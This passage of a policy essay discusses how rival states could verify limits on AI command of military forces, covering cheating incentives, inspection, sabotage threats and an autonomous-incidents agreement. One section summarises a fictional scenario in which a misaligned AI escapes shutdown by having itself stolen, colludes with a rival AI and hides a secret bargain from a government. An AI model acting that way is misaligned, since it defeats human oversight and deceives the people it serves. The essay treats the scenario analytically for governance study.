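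Several weak checks can be enough when combined. Six independent layers would together pass the threshold of 1/3 if each had a 7 percent chance of catching a cheater, and the threshold of 3/4 if each had a 21 percent chance. But the layers would not be independent, because a single undeclared bunker could evade the chips, taps, sensors and interviews at once, leaving only spies and whistleblowers to reveal it. Inspectors also have to catch a cheater before it attacks, since catching it afterward will not reduce its payoff to 2.

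Aarne and Petrie reach a similar result with a model of a race to develop AI. They give a lasting agreement the value 1, and both defeat and catastrophe the value 0. If *U* is the value of winning the race, *c* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win, the agreement is stable when *U*(1 − *c*)*w* is less than 1. In their example, where *U* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, a state would need a 74 percent chance of winning for defecting to be worthwhile. They add that defecting is never worthwhile above a certain risk of catastrophe, and set this threshold at 1/*U*. However, their inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*, or one-third in this example.

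Aarne and Petrie's conclusion that agreements could be stable depends heavily on *U*. If leaders value victory at 2 instead of 1.5, a 56 percent chance of winning is enough to tempt them. In the model, defeat by a rival is also no better than destruction by AI. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most governments would prefer defeat, so racing is more tempting than it is in the model.

### Whether China would cheat

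Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They write that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible.

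The two legal systems do differ, but the difference matters less for AI command because it is held by armed forces, not companies. American agencies have also broken their government's promises, as when CIA officers kept shellfish toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed. Restrictions on chips would do little against a command system that runs on modest hardware. Dodge and Hochberg's best argument is that inspectors could not see a violation. This is largely correct for a hidden system, so what a state would gain by cheating matters as much as its chance of being caught.

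The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a covert research project under Plan A would stay hidden and win, and infers that cheating would not be worth trying. A reader of its blog replied that China could gain even if its project failed, because the deal would slow the United States in the meantime. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that counts only outright victory. A state might also keep an AI in secret command as insurance, with no plan to attack.

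The two sides would also have to agree on what was fair. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that states facing a shared danger can still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects military sites. Terms generous enough to attract Beijing might be unacceptable in Washington, and terms that preserved an American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The same rule on AI command could also affect two armies differently, since an army that had kept its human staffs would lose little, while one that had dissolved them might need a concession, as Japan did in 1922.

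### Inspection and military secrets

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the transparency needed to verify an agreement may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Counting battleships in port revealed little to an attaché, but inspecting a command post would reveal much more, including what its sensors can see, how fast its officers react and which targets they consider most important.

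Confidential computing, which Baker and colleagues describe, can reduce this exposure. A program that both sides have examined runs a test on one side's secret data and releases only the result. An army could use it to test a year of decision logs and report only whether every strike had received at least five minutes of review. But the army might need to keep even that result secret, since the enemy could learn from it that the army needed at least five minutes to respond. The states could limit inspectors to exercises and old records, but the inspectors would then learn less about current practice.

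### When AIs help write the treaty

If two governments use AI to design the verification system or negotiate the terms, the systems they are trying to restrain could shape the agreement. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines such a case in a fictional scenario. A misaligned American AI called Agent-4 learns that its makers may shut it down and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It allies with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI. Several governments put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drones and missiles, partly because it has helped make the world more dangerous.

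As war approaches, Deep-2 and Agent-4 negotiate with Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States. They agree to design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both an arms control treaty between the human governments and a secret bargain among the AIs. The bargain gives Deep-2 half of outer space and Agent-4 and Elara-3 a quarter each. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts. Deep-2, China's AI, tells Beijing about the treaty but not the bargain. Consensus-1 works as designed. The Chinese government learns of the bargain too late and is overthrown in later decades.

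The scenario shows how such a betrayal could happen, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says that events seem to move a bit too fast and end a bit too well, although similar things often happen in the group's war games. The scenario's AIs are also far more capable than a system for directing drones would need to be.

The most useful part may be what the governments do before Consensus-1 is ready. They shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI. The losses are severe, but a human inspector can see whether a cable is cut without trusting an AI. The closest equivalents for AI command are counting officers and removing the equipment that links the AI to weapons. Governments could still use AI to search logs for anomalies, as long as each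 side used its own and neither used the AI it was taking out of command.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article on the state of AI, which includes the claim that inspecting AI is impossible. They edited the text, and Claude's role does not make the claim wrong. But a government that received the same advice from its own command AI would need people who could check it independently.

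### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

States that can't agree on inspection might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe "mutual assured AI malfunction," in which each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project. They say this dynamic may soon exist, and that they are not recommending attacks. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centers. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

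*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises several objections. The threat works only if every important decision maker already believes in it. It would probably be temporary, because better hardware and methods would change what each side needed to attack. It might also make misalignment more likely, since each state would want AI that strongly favored it and policed its rivals.

Threatened sabotage is even less suited to AI command. It depends on seeing the rival's system, which is also hard for inspectors. A cyberattack on a company's data center might not start a war, but an attack on the system that directs a country's forces could look like the start of an invasion. A corrupted AI might also stay in control of its weapons and use them unpredictably, including against the state that corrupted it.

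### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Rivals could reduce some of the danger without withdrawing any command authority from AI. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would set basic rules for encounters with partly or fully autonomous systems and give governments a procedure to follow after an accident. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met on or over the high seas.

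The old rules do not clearly cover machines. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone. According to the article, this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. A new agreement could extend the same protection to drones. It could also require each state to say quickly whether a human had ordered an attack, which would help if an AI had acted on its own. A government might lie, but it would often have good reason to admit an accident that its rival was about to treat as an act of war.

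Such rules need no inspectors at secret sites, because each side can see how the other's drones behave. They are more useful for preventing a crisis than for ending one. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, such confidence-building measures sometimes seemed to fail once a full-blown crisis had begun.

States could also develop verification before they need it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any government-run project to build highly capable AI include a team working on ways to verify future agreements. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Its proposal concerns rapid growth in AI capabilities, but the two governments could use the same talks to test decision logs and observers at military exercises. This would be easier while both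 armies still had the human staffs that observers would need to count.
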